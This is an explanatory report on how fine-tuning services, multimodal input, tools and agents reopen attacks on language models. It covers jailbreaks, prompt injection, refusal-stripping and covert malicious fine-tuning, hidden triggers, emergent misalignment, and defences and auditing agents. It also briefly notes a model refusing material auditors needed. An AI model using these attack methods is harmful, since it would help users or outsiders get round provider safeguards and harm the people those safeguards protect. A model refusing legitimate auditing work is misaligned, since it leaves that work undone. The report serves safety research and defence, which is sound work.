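# How new ways of using AI models reopen attacks that chat safeguards had contained

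## What chat safeguards protect and what a deployment surface is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it also learns to produce material they do not want users to get, such as instructions for writing malicious software. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people have encountered these models in a chat window, and developers have mostly built and tested their safeguards there.

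The same models now do more than chat. Businesses train them further on their own examples. People show them photographs, talk to them aloud, let them read email and have them carry out tasks in a web browser. Each addition gave attackers another way to attack the models, and attacks that seldom worked in chat began to work again. Why this happened depends on what the chat safeguards were.

### Training, filters and hired attackers

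Protection starts inside the model, with refusal training. After the initial training on text, a developer collects requests that the model should decline, along with answers that decline them, and trains the model further until it responds in the same way. People or other models then grade its answers to many more requests, and another round of training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The model becomes very likely to decline requests that resemble the ones in its training, but it has no list of forbidden topics to check, and nobody can say in advance how it will respond to requests that don't resemble them.

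Filters operate around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. They are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check during a conversation whether the user is asking for something dangerous in cybersecurity (input filters) or the model is producing it (output filters), and block the response if so. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the company releases a single model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos with fewer safeguards, so a good part of the protection must lie outside the model.

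Making a filter strict enough to stop more attacks also makes it block more harmless work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin, and made that margin larger than at any earlier launch. A classifier that the company added at the end of June flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands, from ransomware, which the filters should always block, to fixing known bugs, which they should allow. Requests in the middle are harder to classify. For example, penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, looks much like a real attack when judged from the chat alone.

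Red-teamers are paid to try to break these safeguards. Some work for the developer, some for outside firms or government institutes, and others join through bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a flaw. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or changes that let a user get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours in the public bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked for particular tasks. Developers use such findings in the next round of training and filtering, and to check later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions regression tests, which run the jailbreaks from earlier rounds against the new model.

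### From attack surface to deployment surface

Software engineers had to consider new ways into a system long before language models existed. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed a way to tell whether a new version of Windows was more secure than the last one. The method counts opportunities for attack instead of bugs, because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. The paper describes a system's attack surface along three dimensions: the targets an attacker wants to control (with any other programs and data that help in reaching them), the channels that lead to them, and the access rights attached to each. More targets, more channels or more generous rights make the surface larger. The measure can rank two versions of a system that face the same threats, but it cannot show that either is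 secure.

In their Windows figures, turning on Microsoft's web server increased the attack surface of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically but that of Windows Server 2003 only a little, so how much a feature adds depends on how carefully the rest of the system is set up. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) recommends installing only the features you need.

A deployment surface is the same idea applied to a language model. It is a way for people or data to reach a model in use, such as chat, a fine-tuning service, image input or a tool. The analogy is looser for vulnerabilities, which Howard and colleagues define as differences between what a system does and what its makers intended. Makers of ordinary software can often write down what they intend, such as accepting an input of up to 512 characters and reporting an error for anything longer. Nobody has written down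 the intended behaviour of a chat model with that precision, so an engineer who opens a new surface has no specification to check it against and has to find vulnerabilities by experiment.

Deployment surfaces differ mainly in who controls what. In chat, the user controls only their own messages, while the provider controls nearly everything else: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the standing instructions placed before the conversation, the filters and the logs. A fine-tuning API lets customers train the provider's model further on their own examples. This gives them some influence over the weights, although they can't see them, and the provider still screens the examples and runs the training. Researchers who tested GPT-4's new functions in 2023 found that such additions introduced new vulnerabilities.

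Image and audio inputs don't change the model's weights, but they let the user set every pixel or audio sample, which gives much finer control than choosing words. Tools divide control among more people. The user sets the task, the application's developer decides which tools the model may use and with what permissions, and if the model reads email, anyone who sends a message writes part of its input. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to take actions over several steps, can act on any of these inputs. When the agent works in a browser, anyone who can publish a web page can write text that it may read.

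### Two adversaries

That last shift brings in a different kind of attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which users work against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider tries to turn the system away from what its user intended. The jailbreaking user wants forbidden help, and the likely victims are other people. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the model mistakes it for an instruction and leaks the user's files or private messages.

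The defences have to differ too. Refusal training teaches a model to respond to harmful content, and a planted instruction often contains nothing alarming. Forwarding a message is an ordinary task for an assistant, and it becomes harmful when the wrong person asks for it. A provider can also monitor a jailbreaker's account and close it, but someone who plants instructions in a web page may not have an account. A model could be very hard to jailbreak and still be easy to turn against its user, so a good score against one adversary is weak evidence of how well the model resists the other.

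### What an attack success rate counts

Most figures in this field are attack success rates, which mean little unless the reader knows what they are a share of. Suppose a tester tries ten forbidden requests twenty times each on model A, for a total of 200 attempts. Eight attempts succeed, spread over six of the requests. The rate per attempt is 4%, but the rate per scenario, which counts a request as lost if any attempt at it works, is 60%. In the same test on model B, twelve attempts succeed, all on one request that B handles badly, so its rates are 6% per attempt and 10% per scenario. The two rates rank the models differently, with A safer per attempt and B safer per scenario. A's 4% can't be meaningfully compared with B's 10%, because one is a share of attempts and the other a share of requests.

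Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different attackers. The rate per scenario matters to someone who wants one dangerous answer and can keep asking, while the rate per attempt is closer to what matters for an attacker whose email the model will read only once.

Repeated tries can make an unlikely success likely. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries, a number they took from a real comparison. In that comparison, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method on Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for an older method. But their method drew 392 answers to each request and counted the best, while the older one drew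 only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that undisguised requests, with 50 answers drawn for each, succeeded 83% of the time on a version of Llama 2. In another team's tests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the cleverness of the jailbreak explains little of its success.

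The judge that decides which answers count as successes, often another language model, can also distort the measured success rate. If it correctly flags a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, a true success rate of a is measured as t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can be 46% for one and 60% for the other, purely because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems.

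Fable 5 has both kinds of figures. The bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic also ran an automated test in which, SC Media reports, the attacker had 400 turns and could rewind whenever the model blocked it. Attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. The two results do not conflict, because the automated attacker worked under different conditions from the bounty participants.

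### What "contained" meant

Chat safeguards have contained an attack when known versions of it seldom succeed on known tests. A typical figure comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks not yet in the set, and researchers had warned as early as 2023 that failed attacks prove little.

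Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% once the attacks adapted. These were mostly single techniques tested alone, not the stacked safeguards of a commercial product, so the results don't predict how Fable or Astra would perform, but they are a strong reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a fixed test.

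Some defences also fail only under prolonged attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses "prompt injection" to include attacks typed in by the user, automated attackers spent 500 rounds trying to get models to leak protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a 200-round test would have missed their weakness. A filter on the output let no protected information through in 15,000 attacks, though spotting a known secret in an answer is presumably easier than spotting dangerous advice.

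In practice, then, chat safeguards have contained attacks by making jailbreaks take more time and money to find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute examined, but says the expert time needed to find them was rising for some models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, said that time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker using the research nonprofit's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and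 put the cost above $14,000, but warned that this was "not a certificate of safety".

Text jailbreaks never stopped entirely, even on the best-defended models. Days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on it after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everybody, then brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. It also conceded that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is "probably impossible".

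People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June, soon after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt and that Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with industry partners. It grades a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it.

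So the chat safeguards were a set of obstacles, tuned on one surface, that had made known attacks harder there. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, complain that researchers largely study threats to AI systems in isolation, and the work on other surfaces did develop case by case. The table lists seven such cases, with the year a leading developer first offered each surface to customers on a chat model with refusal training. Audio counts from 2024 because ChatGPT's earlier voice feature turned speech into text before the model received it.

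| Case | Surface | Adversary | Year opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals after further training | Fine-tuning API | User | 2023 |
| Covert malicious fine-tuning, with data that looks harmless | Fine-tuning API | User | 2023 |
| Images that lead a model astray | Image input | Mostly the user | 2023 |
| Speech and other sound | Audio input | Mostly the user | 2024 |
| Instructions hidden in documents, emails and tool results | Tools and retrieved text | Third party | 2023 |
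| Harmful tasks carried out step by step | Agents with tools | User | 2023 |
| Agents that operate a browser or a whole computer | Web pages and the screen | User or third party | 2024 |

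## Fine-tuning services and the loss of refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its chat models, and said GPT-4 would follow in the autumn. Customers upload a file of example conversations, usually for mundane reasons such as making a chatbot always answer in German. In OpenAI's example, training on a file of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for three passes cost only $2.40. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. The company has been winding the service down since May 2026.

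OpenAI planned to preserve the model's safety features by screening the training data. It ran each file through its Moderation API, a filter for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. Its announcement did not mention testing the fine-tuned model.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Two months later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo had been trained through the public fine-tuning service on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The researchers then gave the model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers rated 5 rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% with ten examples and 91.8% with a hundred. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights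 Meta had released, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and 80% with a hundred.

As far as the researchers could tell, none of this triggered OpenAI's screening. When they later ran the hundred examples through the Moderation API, it flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy, gave all hundred the worst score. So OpenAI could already have screened for openly harmful data much more effectively in 2023, using a model it was selling at the time.

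Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the graded stage of refusal training.) They used 340 training examples and 59 test requests. One author generated the answers and another labelled them blind, counting partly harmful answers as successes, a looser standard than Qi's. The original GPT-4 answered four of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version answered 56 (94.9%). Two of the four requests the original answered were for tax advice and an article promoting gambling, so the true starting rate was probably close to zero.

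The fine-tuned model also stayed capable, scoring 81.3% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 82.0% before fine-tuning. This matters because an attacker gains little from removing a model's refusals if doing so also makes it much less capable. Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245.

OpenAI responded to their disclosure by filtering some harmful inputs, but their training examples still passed its checks at the time. By December OpenAI was blocking those examples, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), which also covers GPT-4's function-calling and document-retrieval features. When Pelrine and colleagues submitted their own openly harmful data sets to fine-tune GPT-4, the filter rejected those too.

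Harmless training sets passed, and some of them severely weakened the model's refusals. Pelrine and colleagues used 520 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers as Qi's team had. Untuned GPT-4 gave a maximally harmful answer to 0.8% of the requests. After training on a single harmless set, the figure ranged from 1.3% to 71.2%, depending on the set.

These rates come from tests that used the authors' own prompting, which made the fine-tuned models more likely to answer, so an ordinary user typing the same requests would have seen lower rates. For one set they published both rates, 34.4% with the prompting and 23.3% without it. Untuned GPT-4 refused almost everything under the same prompting, so the higher rates for fine-tuned GPT-4 came from the training. GPT-3.5, however, gave maximally harmful answers to 63.7% of the requests before any fine-tuning, whereas Qi's team had measured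 1.8% using other requests and without that prompting.

All these models are now obsolete, and OpenAI was changing its filters while the researchers were still writing up their results. The figures show how little further training it took to break the refusals of 2023 models, but they don't measure what a given service would allow today. The weakness outlasted those models, and the clearest evidence comes from people who were not attempting an attack.

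### Customers who meant no harm

Qi and colleagues also trained their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers often use. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's rate of maximally harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting points differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions. Llama-2's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. After training, the models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests. Careless training settings weakened refusals further.

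A company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, for example, has little reason to test how the tutor responds to requests for malware, and may assume that the original model's refusals are still there. Screening the fine-tuning data can't help much, because the data contains nothing harmful.

It is also hard to predict which harmless data will weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on a sample from Alpaca left GPT-4 at 1.3% in Pelrine's tests, although Alpaca had made GPT-3.5 much less cautious in Qi's. The customer or the provider therefore has to test the finished model.

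More recent models show the same accidental loss of refusals, though at lower measured rates. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 to write database queries. Its rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, as judged by an automated classifier, rose from zero to 12.4%, a large increase for training on a harmless task. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on school mathematics and to 30.9% after training on chat summaries. These rates can't be compared with the 2023 ones to show a trend, because the tasks and the judge differ.

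Developers increasingly fine-tune models to work as agents, and that carries a similar risk. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or of writing and running code, then gave them harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 23.8% of 63 harmful web tasks before the training and 61.9% afterwards, while its refusals fell from 31.7% to 7.9%. The share of harmful coding tasks that Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out rose from 50.2% to 77.8%, and it almost stopped refusing. GPT-4o-mini's share rose less, from 30.1% to 42.0%.

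Some of that increase comes from greater competence. Before training, Llama completed only 2.4% of *harmless* web tasks, so it lacked the skill to carry out most harmful ones too. Qwen2.5-7B refused more of the harmful web tasks after training than before (12.7% against 3.2%), yet it carried out four times as many. Llama and Gemini did lose refusals, but for Qwen on the web, training mostly removed the incompetence that had limited misuse.

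### Why further training weakens refusals

Part of the answer is in what fine-tuning optimises. The training data consist of requests u, each with the answer a that the customer wants and standing instructions s. If the model's weights are θ, training looks for a change Δθ that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum over all examples of

−log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ).

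Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a loss summed over the training examples. Unless some of those examples are refusals, the loss doesn't penalize a change that makes the model more compliant in general, and training will make that change if it helps the model fit the examples. Qi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen with harmless data. New learning may overwrite old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or, since an assistant has to balance helpfulness against caution, hundreds of purely helpful examples may make the model favor helpfulness.

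Neither suggestion fully explains how quickly the attack worked. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five updates of the weights, while the model's safety training had used thousands of examples or more. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes" to the model.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and a partly different team, makes this idea more precise. Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins with "I cannot" is by far most likely to continue as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens, and according to the paper, that is mostly what it does. Further training then only has to shift those tokens back. Hahm and colleagues saw something similar in their agents. Whenever the original Llama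 refused a harmful web task, its response began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, its most likely opening words were ones that started on the task.

The evidence against the shallow view challenges only its broadest version. How deep safety training goes depends on the method developers use. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token of a response. Shallowness seems to result from common training methods, which developers could change.

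Models also seem to represent harm internally even when their behaviour doesn't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal state become easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer, although they are clear only when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe still identified the harmful parts of a task in agents that went on to carry it out. They had trained it on chat requests, so its accuracy on web tasks is uncertain. Together, the two results still suggest that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm largely in place but stops it from affecting the first words of the answer. If so, repair should require few resources, and some of the newer defences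 below support this.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause damage that a test of refusals would miss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to respond to harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving malicious advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, as rated by another copy of GPT-4o, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

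These models still mostly refused harmful requests, while models that the team had fine-tuned to drop their refusals complied with them but otherwise behaved normally. A provider that checks a customer's model only for refusals could therefore approve one that gives dangerous advice to people who didn't ask for it.

Researchers have not settled what causes this effect. Training on the same insecure code did not produce it when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns an apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Other teams have found internal features, including a "toxic persona", that such training strengthens and that then become active on unrelated questions. The loss of safety training cannot fully explain the effect, because it also appears in a model that never had safety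 training.

Estimates of how common this misalignment is vary between studies. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, using 240 prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Only two of the 12 showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original eight questions had been selected for interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, not 20%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, and suggests that quirks of the data and the evaluation, such as the length of responses, may account for part of what others have measured. The newest benchmark, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Not All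 Misalignment Is Alike*, tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across eight open models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways, which makes any single percentage, including the original 20%, hard to interpret.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues thought it would not, because task skill and misalignment kept rising together throughout the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could stop at a point where the model had at least 90% of the skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Some misalignment may have remained undetected at that point, but the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned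 is wide enough to be useful. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they slowed its learning instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

A good result on standard questions may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers diluted the insecure code with harmless data, one of the usual remedies. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 then looked aligned in the standard evaluation, but still misbehaved when the setting resembled the coding data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in a review of such remedies, notes that they lowered the rate of misbehavior even in those settings, but the improvement is smaller than the standard test implies.

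### Keeping refusals through training

The first defence was to add refusals to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues added a hundred safety examples to their hundred harmful ones, which cut GPT-3.5's rate of maximally harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding a thousand safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. It proposed a training objective that penalises changes to those tokens and leaves the rest of the answer free to adapt.

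Zhang and colleagues compared later methods based on both ideas with their own, which repairs the model after the customer's fine-tuning by briefly training it on a single, carefully chosen example of a refusal. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on database queries.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Score on the customer's task | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
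| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | none |
| Safety data during training (Lisa) | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 hours |
| Limits on changes to opening tokens (ConstrainedSFT) | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 hours |
| A safety signal for each token during training (STAR-DSS) | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 hours |
| One refusal example afterwards (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 hours |

On GPT-4.1, where OpenAI's service required at least ten examples, the repair brought the share of harmful requests answered from 12.4% back to zero in under a minute of computing, while barely reducing the model's general ability. It also brought the rate from 95.5% to zero on a Llama-3.1-8B that the team had deliberately trained on harmful examples. But the repair restores a model's original tendency to refuse and adds little to it. Mistral-7B answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and still answered 16.4% after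 harmful training and repair. The tests also used fixed sets of requests, and nobody adapted an attack to the repaired model. As the previous section described, other defences did badly against adapted attacks.

Hahm and colleagues defend agents without changing the model's weights. Their method, PING, begins each of the agent's responses with a sentence, found by automatic search, that steers it towards refusing harmful tasks and carrying on with harmless ones. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8. The search was worthwhile because simply starting every response with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks but also cut its success on harmless ones by more than half. Even with PING, the Llama agent refused only 35.6% of the harmful coding tasks.

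A provider could also remove the damaging examples before they do any harm, if it could tell which ones they are. Screening for harmful *content* misses examples that look innocent and still weaken refusals, so Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, screen for harmful *effect*. They take a harmful request and define a safety score S as the model's preference for opening its answer with "I" (as in "I can't") over "Sure". For each training example x, with training loss L, they then compute, leaving aside an adjustment for the training algorithm,

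score(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S.

Each gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space in which its quantity rises fastest. Training on x moves the weights against ∇L, so if x has a large positive score, training on it would lower S. GradShield drops the examples with the highest scores and trains again. The method relies on the first word of the answer, which is where the problem lies according to the shallow view.

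Hu and colleagues tested filters for fine-tuning data on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 useful examples and 100 openly harmful ones. Without filtering, the fine-tuned model answered 98% of harmful requests. Filtering with OpenAI's Moderation API reduced that only to 75%, while Meta's Llama Guard reduced it to 7% and GradShield to 1%. When the harmful data was subtler, the model answered 75% of harmful requests without filtering, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield. GradShield was much less effective only when nearly all the data was harmful. With 90% harmful data, the model still answered a quarter of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering.

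This filtering would add almost nothing to an honest customer's cost, because the provider trains as usual, tests the model, and filters the data only if the model fails. For a contaminated file, scoring the examples adds about 25% to the cost of a typical job, and the provider must also retrain on the remaining examples. The method depends on the first test being accurate. Hu and colleagues assume that it is, and they explicitly do not consider training data whose harm is disguised so that a safety test would miss it.

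## Hidden misuse of fine-tuning and attempts to detect it

Covert malicious fine-tuning prepares a model for harmful use by training it on data that looks harmless. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, reported that a GPT-4 model trained this way followed harmful instructions 99% of the time and passed checks on its training data, behaviour, inputs and outputs. Defenders have since been looking for ways to detect such fine-tuning.

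### Where a provider can check

The provider of a closed model handles every stage of a fine-tuning job, so it can check the customer's data, the training, the finished model and how people later use it.

The simplest way to detect misuse is to check the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a filter that scans each file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training starts. If any content exceeds a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. A good filter would stop the openly harmful files that got through in 2023, but not files whose harmful content it can't detect.

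The provider can also change the training so that harmful examples do less damage. *Antibody* (2026) weakens their influence on the model's weights, but must do so without hurting performance on an honest customer's task. Booster, one of the defences covered by *TamperBench* (2026), adds a term to the initial safety training that reduces how much the model would learn from later harmful training. *SLDR* (2026) restores selected layers of the model using the provider's own collection of harmful requests paired with safe answers.

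*Antibody* assumes that a bad training file mixes harmless examples with ones in which the answer complies with a harmful request, but covert data need not contain any examples of the second kind. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that screening whole examples can miss harmful content inside them, and proposed a training method that controls what the model learns from each token.

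Providers can test a model after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses each finished model in 13 categories, from harassment to advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the model for the same purpose. These tests can catch an accidental loss of refusals, but they are much less likely to catch a model that misbehaves only under conditions the tester doesn't know about.

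The remaining chance to detect misuse comes when the fine-tuned model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds a high threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks, or block a single user of another developer's application. But the guide describes this process only for GPT-5 and later models, and the models that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. A customer's fine-tuned model may therefore get less of this monitoring than the standard models.

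### The limit of judging examples one at a time

Most of these filters use pointwise detection, which judges each training example or exchange separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that such screening cannot be sufficient, and called for defences that consider many items together.

A data set can have a property that doesn't show in any single example. Similarly, one roll of a die can't show that the die is loaded, because a fair die can land on any number too. It takes many rolls to see that sixes come up too often.

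Suppose a filter gives each example x a suspicion score f(x) and rejects a file if any score exceeds a threshold, and that every example in a malicious file could have come from an honest customer. If the provider lowers the threshold until the malicious file fails, honest files containing the same examples fail too. A better f doesn't solve this, because an example gets the same score whichever file it is in. Counting suspicious requests per account, as OpenAI does, also helps little if each request looks innocent on its own. The provider needs to judge the file as a whole, preferably together with the model trained on it.

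### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to investigate fine-tuned models before release and rate their risk from 0 to 10. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for auditing. The researchers would have had trouble using Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards led it to refuse some of the material an auditor has to handle.

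The auditor can read training examples one by one or request a summary from a cheaper model, which reads the whole file in chunks. It can ask the models from before and after the customer's training the same question and compare their answers. It can write and run short programs. It can also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, either unchanged or adapted to something it has found in the data.

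The adapted test matters because a covertly trained model may misbehave only when prompted in a specific way it learned during training, in which case the standard test finds nothing wrong. The training file usually contains some trace of that kind of prompt, so an auditor that has read the file can guess what to try. If the fine-tuned model then gives harmful answers and the original doesn't, the training is the likely cause.

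Egler and colleagues reproduced eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two used covert malicious fine-tuning. Others included one that gave the model a hidden trigger and one that mixed a little harmful data into a training file of many harmless examples. For comparison, they trained five models on benign data: two general collections of instructions and answers, a set about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools they tried, and report more than 1,400 audits in total.

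When the auditor had every tool available and a score of 9 or 10 counted as an alarm, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models (90 of 160) and 1% of the audits of benign models (1 of 100). It caught each of the eight attacks at least once, but some far more often than others. The table gives the share of malicious audits it flagged at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
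|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running programs (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The simpler checks did badly on the same models. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged nothing in most of the eight data sets. In two others it flagged some examples, but these came from a harmless public collection that the researchers had built on, and in one of the two it missed every planted example. Several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard test, which was run without access to the data.

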